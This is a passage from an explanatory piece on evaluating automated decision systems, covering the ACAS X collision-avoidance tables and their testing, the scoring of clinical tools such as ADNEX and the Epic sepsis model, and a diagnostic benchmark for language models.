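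In a test on detecting faked videos, an AI model's predictions contained about 65 percent of the value of all the available information, while people's own decisions contained about 15 percent. When people could see the predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30 percent, so much of the predictions' value went unused. The method is difficult to apply to cars because it needs many recorded outcomes, and very few passes involve a child stepping out.

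### How the assessor's figures change the verdict

All these calculations depend on the assessor's probabilities and costs, which may be wrong. The table changes only the assumed chance of a child being on a street without the cue.

| Assumed chance without the cue | Avoidable loss if the car slows only on the cue | Avoidable loss if the car always slows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.729 |
| 0.0005 | 0 | 0.045 |
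| 0.0006 | 0.126 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.810 | 0 |

The verdict on the two cars reverses at a probability between 0.0005 and 0.0006, and probabilities this small are hard to estimate. In 5,000 passes without the cue, an assessor should expect half a child on average if the true chance is 0.0001 and three if it is 0.0006. Seeing exactly one child would be only about twice as likely under the lower figure, so it would be weak evidence for choosing between them. Hullman and colleagues use the term "prior loss" for the loss that arises when the agent's starting probabilities differ from the assessor's. That difference can just as well come from the assessor's mistake as from the agent's.

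Assessors can check how large an error it would take to overturn a verdict. If each action's expected loss could be wrong by up to ε, the difference between two actions could be wrong by up to 2ε. During a school drop-off, slowing is better by 16.29 units, so the verdict holds unless the errors exceed about 8 units each. Without the cue, keeping speed is better by only 0.81 units, and errors slightly over 0.4 units each could reverse that. An assessor can therefore be confident in criticising a car that keeps its speed past a school drop-off, but should be much more cautious about criticising one that slows on a quiet street.

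Qian and colleagues prove that, over a journey of *H* steps, an error of up to ε in the assessor's value function adds up to 2*H*ε to the possible discrepancy in the agent's measured risk. An error of up to φ in the reward for each step adds up to *H*(*H* + 1)φ, because a wrong reward at one step also affects the value of earlier ones. With 100 steps and errors of 0.1, these amounts are 20 and 1,010. They are worst cases, but a small average shortfall over a long simulated drive means little if the rewards are rough guesses.

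A disagreement about costs is different from a factual error. If an assessor makes both collision costs ten times higher than the manufacturer did, the car that slows only on the cue has an avoidable loss of 0.81, but none under the manufacturer's costs. Calculating the loss under both sets of costs shows whether the assessor objects to the software or to the costs. For cases where nobody agrees on the costs, Guo and colleagues also describe a test of whether one model's information is more valuable than another's under every scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. If it is, the dispute does not affect which model is more informative.

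When nobody can calculate the best possible result, an assessor may have to use another AI system as the standard, and the choice of system can change the ranking. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, measured how far language models fell short of a stronger model in conversation. When each model judged the answers itself, Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest shortfall of four models, at 0.034, and Llama-3.1-8B had 0.119. With an outside model as the judge, their shortfalls rose to 0.208 and 0.221, and the larger Qwen2.5-72B had the smallest, at 0.122. Collecting more judgments from the same judge would make these figures more precise but would not correct the judge's bias.

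## Testing collision avoidance for aircraft and drones

Engineers can get much closer to the best informed policy in the air than on a city street. In the last minute before two aircraft would collide, a handful of numbers describe the situation and only a few manoeuvres are worth considering, so a computer can work out the best response to each situation in advance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded a family of systems that work this way, called Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). The Xa version is for airliners, Xu for uncrewed aircraft and sXu for small drones.

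Xa is the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners have carried since the 1990s. Both systems advise pilots to climb, descend or level off. TCAS uses hand-written rules, as Katz, Moss and colleagues explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and, if the aircraft would pass too close, compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after 5 seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest advisory that gives enough.

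### Computing the table

ACAS X replaces these rules with a table that lists the expected penalty for every advisory in every state. A state in Xa consists of the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. Xu and sXu can also advise turns, because many drones climb slowly. The states for turns include the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading.

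The highest penalty is for a near-collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert carries a much smaller penalty. Without these smaller penalties, the system would alert so often that pilots would stop trusting it.

The designers also need a model of what may happen next. In their model, the other aircraft, called the intruder, accelerates at random, usually only slightly, and the pilot has a fixed chance of responding in each second. If that chance were 1 in 5 (an invented figure), the average response would take 5 seconds, but 7 percent of pilots would still not have responded after 12 seconds.

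Dynamic programming then fills in the table backwards, starting from the moment when the aircraft are closest. The cost of advisory *a* in state *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *c* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability that state *s*′ comes next, and the minimum is the cost of the best advisory in that state. Suppose a near-collision costs 1,000 and an alert costs 10. If a climb one second before closest approach still leaves a 10 percent chance of a near-collision, its cost is 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 110. The computer uses such figures to calculate the costs one second earlier, and so on back to the start of the encounter.

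*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that an early version of the system took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer to produce a table of about 300 megabytes. Its advice surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When the intruder is at nearly the same altitude, the best action can be to wait until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher, because an early advisory might have to be reversed.

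### Choosing an advisory in flight

The table assumes the exact state is known, but sensors are imperfect. Once a second, ACAS X therefore updates its belief state, which gives the probability of each possible state. It then multiplies each advisory's cost in each state by that state's probability, adds up the results, and picks the advisory with the lowest total.

Suppose closest approach is 10 seconds away, and the intruder is either 250 feet above (70 percent likely) or 100 feet below (30 percent likely). The penalties in this example are invented.

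| Advisory | Cost if 250 ft above | Cost if 100 ft below | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 500 | 164 |
| Descend | 12 | 910 | 281 |
| Climb | 160 | 110 | 145 |

The best advisory is to climb, although the intruder is probably above. In the time left, the aircraft can't climb far enough to reach an intruder 250 feet above, but a descent would take it very close to one 100 feet below. A system that used only the most likely position, or only the average position of 145 feet above, would advise a descent. TCAS works from a single estimate of this kind. If the chance that the intruder is above rose past about 74 percent, giving no advisory would be best, and descending would be best only past 98 percent.

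This method approximates the solution to the full POMDP. The costs in the table are calculated as if the system will know the exact state from the next second onwards, so they leave out the benefit of a manoeuvre that would improve the sensors' view. This omission matters less here than for the car beside the parked van, because most aircraft carry transponders that report their altitude.

### From simulated encounters to approval

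Near-collisions are too rare for flight tests to measure how well a system prevents them, so developers rely on simulation. They first build an encounter model, which describes statistically how aircraft behave when close together. The main American model draws on nine months of radar data covering much of the country. One part generates a starting situation and another the second-to-second movements of each aircraft. The model preserves relationships in the data, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster.

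Developers then simulate millions of encounters with and without the system. The risk ratio is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) compared ACAS X with TCAS on identical encounters.

| | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions the system caused | 1.62% | 0.81% |
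| Near-collisions it failed to prevent | 1.90% | 0.67% |
| Risk ratio | 3.60% | 1.48% |

The percentages are shares of the near-collisions that would happen without any system. The published TCAS figures do not quite add up. For every 10,000 near-collisions without a system, 148 would happen with ACAS X, including 81 caused by ACAS X itself. Developers examine the near-collisions a system causes especially closely, because a low ratio can hide them.

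A risk ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions it assumes. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts collision risk about 8-fold if one aircraft has it and 62-fold if both have it and respond. These reductions correspond to risk ratios of about 0.125 and 0.016. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) gives the International Civil Aviation Organization's targets as 0.18 against an intruder without a collision avoidance system and 0.04 against one with a system. The standards body ASTM also uses 0.18 for small drones facing cooperative intruders.

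The alert rate measures how much a system disrupts flights to achieve this safety. More than 80 percent of recorded TCAS alerts in busy American airspace came during normal operations, and about half involved aircraft that were deliberately passing 500 feet apart vertically. A system could achieve an excellent risk ratio by alerting in all these cases, so developers have to report both the risk ratio and the alert rate.

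Random simulation is an inefficient way to find rare failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) instead let a search program control the chance events in a simulation. They trained the program with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching a near-collision and for getting there through likely events. For instance, a failure that needs three 1-in-10 events, with a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, would earn a higher reward than one that needs a 1-in-a-million swerve. Almost any system fails if the other aircraft swerves into its path at the last moment, so likelier failures are more useful to designers.

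Another version of the search looks for encounters in which ACAS X has a near-collision and TCAS does not. Lee and colleagues used both methods on ACAS X prototypes and gave the results to the system's developers. The search can't prove that a system has no failures, and the accuracy of its failure ranking depends on the accuracy of the probabilities in the simulation.

Flight tests check whether the simulations are realistic and whether pilots accept the alerts. Crews flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests of Xa. A nine-month trial of Xa in ordinary operations led to changes in its traffic warnings and tracking software.

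The standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe then publish the performance requirements, the tests and the computer code for the decision logic. RTCA published its standards for Xa in 2018, Xu in 2020 and sXu in 2022. Aviation authorities still have to approve each manufacturer's equipment and its installation. After an incident, an investigator with the recorded inputs could in principle run the published logic and see the expected cost of every advisory, while few car crash investigators have anything comparable.

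### Tuning the costs

Holland and colleagues' version of ACAS X took nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still did not resolve the conflict. The optimisation had worked as intended, but its penalties did not reflect how confusing such a sequence would be for pilots.

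The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. It also added a penalty for advisories that differed greatly from what the aircraft was already doing. After each round, the team replayed recorded encounters and compared the results with those from TCAS. Over the nine rounds, it examined hundreds of encounters by hand.

The final version of ACAS X reversed its advice about two thirds less often than TCAS and issued 28 percent fewer disruptive climb and descend advisories. Total alerts fell by 59 percent according to the paper's summary, or 50 percent according to its main text. ACAS X had to strengthen its advisories 6 percent more often, because it tends to start with a gentle one.

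If an auditor had measured avoidable loss using the penalties the system was designed to minimise, they would have found almost none in either the first version or the last. The first version's fault was in the penalties themselves, and finding it took people who knew how pilots react. An auditor should therefore ask who set the penalties, what behaviour led them to make changes, and whether anyone outside the design team reviewed the result.

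### When the model is wrong

Even with a well-chosen cost function, the table is optimal only for the situations and behaviour in the model. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X issued 38 percent more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways. The designers had not modelled these approaches, in which aircraft fly close together on purpose, so the system treated normal flying as a threat. They later developed a separate table for these approaches.

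Late pilot responses can matter more. Suppose a level aircraft receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, 20 seconds before closest approach. If the pilot responds after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at 0.25 g, the aircraft gains about 336 feet, compared with about 161 feet after a 12-second delay. A table that assumed a 5-second response would understate the risk of waiting to alert. It would also never alert in the last 5 seconds, even though a quick pilot might still avoid the collision.

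Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer note in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that a system optimised for pilots who always respond as expected can become less safe when pilots do not. The researchers therefore extended the method to allow for uncertain responses, which makes the system's advice more robust to the delays included in the model.

Pilots may also do the opposite of what the system advises. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended because an air traffic controller had told them to, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that one crew was not complying and advising the other to climb.

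Because the encounter model comes from radar data, it can expose errors in the simpler model behind the table, but not errors that both models share, such as leaving out a manoeuvre that a new kind of drone can perform. Katz and colleagues note that developers have to rely on expert judgment when they have too little data on a new type of aircraft. A risk ratio for such an aircraft is therefore weaker evidence than one for airliners, however many encounters the developers simulate.

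The table is also optimal only among the advisories it can choose from. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* tested a system that gave helicopters and air taxis only speed-change advisories, so that they could stay on their planned routes. Slowing down only delays a head-on collision. In encounters with a hovering aircraft, the risk ratio was 0.209 with speed changes and 0.028 with climbs and descents.

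### Drones, delay and learned policies

A drone's remote pilot may respond especially slowly, because messages travel both ways and the pilot may consult an air traffic controller. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares ACAS Xu with a predictive controller. Every second, the predictive controller plans the drone's turns for the next two minutes. If a response takes 12 seconds, it uses the part of an earlier plan meant for the present moment, so its command is less out of date.

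The researchers simulated two aircraft on straight collision courses, with four crossing angles and two combinations of speed. The table shows results when both aircraft had the same system. "Too close" means the aircraft broke a wider safety margin, which is based partly on a projected miss distance of 4,000 feet.

| Delay and sensors | Too close: Xu | Too close: controller | Near-collisions: Xu | Near-collisions: controller | Extra distance: Xu | Extra distance: controller |
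|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s, perfect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5 km | 1.9 km |
| 12 s, perfect | 25% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 7.5 km | 2.7 km |
| 12 s, with errors | 38% | 0% | 0.375% | 0% | 10.2 km | 2.7 km |

The 12.5 percent figure represents one near-collision in eight encounters. Near-collisions were much rarer when sensor errors made each run slightly different, so the one failure probably depended on the exact geometry of that encounter. The wider margin and the extra distance are better evidence of a real difference.

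However, the controller knew the other aircraft's intended route, while ACAS Xu knew only its current position and movement. Some of the controller's advantage must come from that extra information. To compare the planning methods fairly, the researchers would have to hide the routes from the controller. The results suggest that drones could benefit from sharing routes, at least when the aircraft keep to them.

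Another possible replacement for the table is a neural network that learns its policy by trial and error. In *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022) tuned the penalties in such a network's reward function and tested the network against ACAS Xu. The near-collision rate was 0.24 percent for the network and 0.10 percent for Xu, in a test set that deliberately included many near-collisions. Training was also unstable, whereas dynamic programming produces the same table every time. With one set of penalties, three networks that differed only in their random starting values and training samples alerted in 19, 92 and 32 percent of encounters.

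### Compressing the table into a neural network

The full ACAS X tables are too large for many flight computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a heavily reduced table for ACAS Xu's turn advice exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network trained to imitate the table is much smaller, but an assessor then has to check whether it gives the same advice.

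Christensen and colleagues tested this on simplified, open-source versions of the tables. Their networks matched 99.65 percent of the entries for turns and 97.77 percent of those for climbs and descents, which still left roughly 800,000 wrong entries for climbs and descents. The researchers stored the correct advice for every mismatch in a small extra table, which the system checks before it uses the network. This "safety net" guarantees the right advice at every point in the original table, but not at every position between those points. The real tables are far larger, so they would need much larger safety nets.

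A neural network that perfectly copies a table of collision-avoidance advice also copies the table's mistakes, so an assessor has to test what happens when the advice steers an aircraft. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested 45 such networks this way. They started from near-collisions and worked backwards to see whether the networks' advice could have led there. They assumed perfect sensors, instant responses and an intruder that flew straight, and still found near-collisions, usually within a minute of computing. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder behind it when the network's advice was to turn back.

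Random testing could easily have missed such cases. When the aircraft began at different altitudes, 1.5 million simulations produced an average of only 0.07 near-collisions. The networks imitated an early prototype, so these failures are only weak evidence about the approved Xu system. An assessor would have to run the original table through the same encounters to determine whether the fault came from the compression or was already in the table.

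## Judging diagnostic tools

Engineers can compute the best advisory for an aircraft because a few numbers describe the whole encounter. Nobody can compute the best decision for a hospital patient that way, so an assessor has to look for particular faults in a diagnostic tool. The tool may prompt treatment at the wrong probability of disease, warn too late to help, or ask for the wrong tests.

### Acting at the right probability

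Suppose a miss costs *B*, the benefit a sick patient loses by going untreated, and a false alarm costs *H*, the harm that treatment does to someone without the disease. If the probability of disease is *p*, leaving the patient untreated has an expected cost of *pB*, and treating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*H*. The two are equal at the treatment threshold:

*p*<sub>t</sub> = *H*/(*B* + *H*) = 1/(1 + *B*/*H*)

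If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, doctors should treat when the probability is above 10 percent. The same formula gives the threshold of 1 in 1,900 for the car passing the parked van.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues warn in *The threshold model revisited* (2018) that this formula does not suit a tool that predicts the event the treatment aims to prevent, because it would count that event twice. For such a tool, the threshold is the harm of the treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg give an example in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019) of a drug that prevents 10 percent of heart attacks but causes a serious side effect in 1 percent of patients. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, only people with a heart attack risk above 10 percent should take the drug. If the drug prevented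 20 percent of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5 percent.

Decision curve analysis uses the threshold to score a tool on a group of patients. The score is the net benefit:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*<sub>t</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>)

TP is the number of true positives (patients with the disease whom the tool flags), FP is the number of false positives and *n* is the number of patients. The last fraction equals *H*/*B*, so it converts false positives into the same units as true positives. An analyst calculates the tool's net benefit at each reasonable threshold and compares it with the net benefits of treating everyone and treating nobody.

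*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses as its case study ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The table shows its results for 894 women at a 10 percent threshold.

| ADNEX's estimate | Malignant | Benign |
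|---|---|---|
| 10 percent or more | 414 | 164 |
| Under 10 percent | 20 | 296 |

The net benefit of using ADNEX is 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9 = 0.44. Giving all the women advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0.43, and giving it to none would have a net benefit of 0. Compared with giving all of them advanced surgery, ADNEX spares 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation but misses 20 cancers. If nine unnecessary operations count as much as one correctly treated cancer, sparing those 296 women is equivalent to treating about 33 cancers correctly. After subtracting the 20 missed cancers, the net gain is equivalent to about 13 more women with cancer getting the right operation.

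The cut-off has to reflect how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For a doctor who considers a miss 19 times as bad, the right cut-off is 5 percent. If that doctor kept the 10 percent cut-off, sparing the 296 women would make up for only about 16 missed cancers, and using ADNEX would be worse than giving everyone advanced surgery. Clinicians from several countries put the reasonable range at 5 to 40 percent. ADNEX did better than both alternatives throughout that range when its cut-off was adjusted to match.

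Accuracy, the share of patients a tool classifies correctly, ignores how harmful each kind of error is. In a hypothetical example from Vickers and colleagues, 10 percent of men with a raised result on a prostate blood test have an aggressive cancer. A second test detects 40 percent of those cancers and correctly clears 90 percent of the other men. Out of 1,000 men, it finds 40 cancers and raises 90 false alarms, so it is 85 percent accurate. Declaring every man healthy would be 90 percent accurate but would find no cancers. At a threshold of 10 percent, the test has a net benefit of 30 correctly treated men per 1,000, compared with zero for performing a biopsy on everyone or on no one.

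The threshold also works only if the tool is well calibrated, meaning that about 10 percent of the patients it puts at 10 percent risk have the disease, and likewise for other risks. The most common measure of diagnostic tools, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), does not measure calibration. It is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC depends only on how a tool ranks patients, dividing every risk by ten would not change it. But a man whose real risk was 40 percent would then be told it was 4 percent, and would probably decline a biopsy.

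ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, distinguished malignant from benign tumours well (AUROC 0.91), but there were 23 percent more cancers than it predicted. After Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities, it missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Its accuracy at the 10 percent cut-off fell, so an assessor who relied on accuracy would have rejected the correction.

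Good calibration does not prove that a tool helps patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe harmful self-fulfilling prophecies, in which a prediction comes true because it changes treatment. Suppose a tool predicts that certain patients will die even with treatment. If doctors therefore stop treating them and they die, the tool will appear to have been right.

### Counting only the warnings that came in time

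Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health records company Epic Systems, is one of the most widely used tools for predicting sepsis. The first version gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested that version on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a chosen moment and counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, as the hospital did. They repeated this for different moments.

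| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until clinicians recognised possible sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Kamran and colleagues assumed that clinicians had recognised possible sepsis when they first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, they ordered one of these before the patient met the formal criteria. A warning after the first order is of little use because it is unlikely to change what clinicians do. Before the first order, 5 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as the share among all patients, so an alert gave doctors no useful information.

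One likely reason is that the Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Kamran and colleagues compared it with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. The simple model's AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so part of the drop came from having less data early in a stay. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, as one would expect if its score partly reflected doctors' suspicions.

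The study covered one hospital, and a lactate test does not prove that a doctor has recognised sepsis. The AUROC also depends on which medical order counts as recognition. It was 0.53 if only blood cultures counted and 0.61 if only fluids did.

Even a correct prediction of when a patient will meet the formal criteria for sepsis may come too late. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, showed 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the widely used Sepsis-3 definition. That figure may be too high, because all eight patients had sepsis and clinicians may be readier to treat in a survey than on a busy ward. But if it is even roughly right, a tool that predicts the formal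 criteria two hours ahead will usually prompt treatment too late.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 counting only predictions made before clinicians acted. That is a large improvement over the first version, but doctors could see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. In two of the four health systems, the typical warning came less than five hours before the patient met the sepsis criteria, later than the surveyed clinicians would have started treatment.

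Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the first problem by running the second version without showing its scores to anyone. Its AUROC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two others. They concluded that the model's performance did not get significantly worse when they counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis. That was true for predictions made before a blood culture or antibiotics, but the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order.

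Hindsight can also inflate these figures in a subtler way. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored the second version in two ways on the same 31,951 stays. The first used the highest score from the 8 hours before sepsis began for each patient who developed it, and the highest score from the whole stay for every other patient. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. But ward staff don't know in advance when those 8 hours will be, and this method ignores false alarms that a sepsis patient sets off earlier.

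Tuttle and colleagues then checked each stay hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed a high score within 8 hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often silence repeated alerts, and when the researchers simulated an 8-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC was 0.53. Under this rule, an early false alert could suppress a later true one.

| Study | Model | AUROC per patient | AUROC before clinicians acted | AUROC per prediction |
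|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues | Version 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 | Not reported |
| Wong and colleagues | Version 2, adapted locally | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Version 2, trained locally | 0.89 | 0.75 before a lactate order | 0.84 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Version 2, not adapted | 0.86 | Not reported | 0.62 |

The studies differ in their patients, definitions and time limits, so small differences between rows mean little. Local training may explain some of the gap between 0.62 and the other figures in the last column.

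The value of an alert depends on what staff do in response. In Wong and colleagues' study, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Responding is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching that case outweighs the burden of 20 to 34 unnecessary responses. That may well be true if the response is a quick check by a nurse, but responding is much harder to justify if every alert leads to antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues found that the model was poorly calibrated and had a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms matter little.

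The same problem affects newer models for children, in whom sepsis is rarer. The Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* describes models developed from more than 1.6 million emergency visits. The models reached an AUROC above 0.92, but at sensitive settings only one in every 45 to 68 children they flagged went on to develop sepsis. Their inputs include the urgency category that staff assign on arrival, so some of their success may also come from clinicians' judgment.

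### Asking for the right information

The sepsis models work with data the hospital has already collected, but a doctor also has to decide whether to collect more. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and act on the result.

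Suppose a missed case causes 9 units of harm, an unnecessary treatment causes 1 and the test causes 0.05. The test detects 90 percent of cases and correctly clears 80 percent of healthy patients. Testing is then the best choice when the probability of disease is between about 3 and 44 percent. Outside that range, the result would change the treatment decision too rarely, or for too little gain, to justify the test. A more harmful test would narrow the range.

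Real patients may have any of hundreds of diseases, and each result affects which test is worth doing next. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark to test this skill. They took 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and turned each one into a step-by-step exercise:

1. The doctor or AI system reads two or three sentences about the patient.
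2. It can then ask questions or order specific tests. A language model with access to the full case reveals only what was requested.
3. Each test has a price from an American health system's list, and each round of questions costs $300 as a visit.
4. When the doctor or AI system commits to a diagnosis, a second language model grades it against the published one. An answer counts as correct if it would lead to largely the same care.

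Microsoft also built a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another picks the tests that best distinguish between them, a third argues against the leading theory, a fourth objects to wasteful tests, and a fifth checks for errors.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
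| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

For an assessor, the most useful part of the study is the comparison between o3 and MAI-DxO. Both used the same underlying model, but when MAI-DxO was given a budget, it was slightly more accurate at less than a third of the cost. At least $5,400 of o3's average bill was therefore avoidable. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

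The comparison with physicians is much weaker. The 21 doctors were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and the researchers barred them from search engines and other online references, partly because the published answers were online. In practice, doctors can look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. Referring a puzzling case can fully meet the medical standard of care, but it would have earned no credit in this study. The physicians also saw only the 56 most recent cases, but this doesn't explain the gap, since the AI systems did better on those cases than on the full set.

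The cases are also unusual, since the journal chose them for being difficult and instructive, and none of the patients turned out to be healthy. So the benchmark cannot show how often a system would diagnose a rare disease in someone with a minor complaint. Price is also an incomplete measure of a test's burden on a patient, because it leaves out pain, risk and delay. The AI models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher, but the benchmark would still have these limitations.

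Newer studies use more ordinary cases. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) tested ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on real emergency patients with chest pain. The best model was right in only about half the cases, and every model missed at least a quarter of the diagnoses that needed urgent treatment. The test did not include the strongest closed models, so we can conclude little about them. But the results show that success on famous puzzles may not carry over to everyday emergencies.

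The advantage of a simulated panel may not carry over either. *GraphDx* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO, using DeepSeek-V3, cost $1,497 per patient on real hospital records, compared with $340 for GraphDx. *CDPR* (2026) found that training a single model to choose tests worked better than having several models deliberate, because each round of discussion tended to add a confirmatory test. Both papers were promoting their own methods, but both report that deliberation can make testing more expensive.

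### Untested patients and unrecorded signs

Real records contain results only for tests that someone ordered. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) uses the records of 1,834 patients with abdominal pain. If the AI system requests a test that the patient never had, it is charged the full price and receives only a notice that no result exists. A system that chose a better test than the original doctors did would therefore look wasteful. Microsoft's benchmark avoids this by having a language model invent a plausible result when the record has none. This is fairer to a system that requests a test the doctors didn't order, but the result is still a guess.

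Missing tests also distort the count of correct diagnoses. Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department with chest pain, and doctors test 200 of them for a heart attack and find that 40 had one. Another 16 of the 800 untested people also had heart attacks, which go undetected. If a tool flags 10 of those 16, an evaluator who treats untested patients as healthy will count 10 correct warnings as false alarms and conclude that the doctors missed nobody. Wong and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their sepsis study, which could not include patients with sepsis who never received cultures and antibiotics.

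In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer dealt with this problem by looking at what happened to patients afterwards. They used a model to estimate each emergency patient's risk of a heart attack and compared it with doctors' decisions about testing. Doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably too low for them to benefit. They also left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had serious heart problems or died. The researchers checked these findings by comparing shifts with higher and lower testing rates.

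Later outcomes also help with the problem that doctors notice things that never reach the record. A patient may look grey, struggle to finish a sentence or seem much more frightened than last time. A doctor who overrules a tool that puts the risk at 2 percent may have made a mistake or may have noticed something missing from the tool's data. Because the doctor and the tool have different information, the tool's estimate alone cannot show that the doctor was wrong. The first Epic model, however, had indirect access to what doctors had noticed, because its inputs included antibiotic orders.

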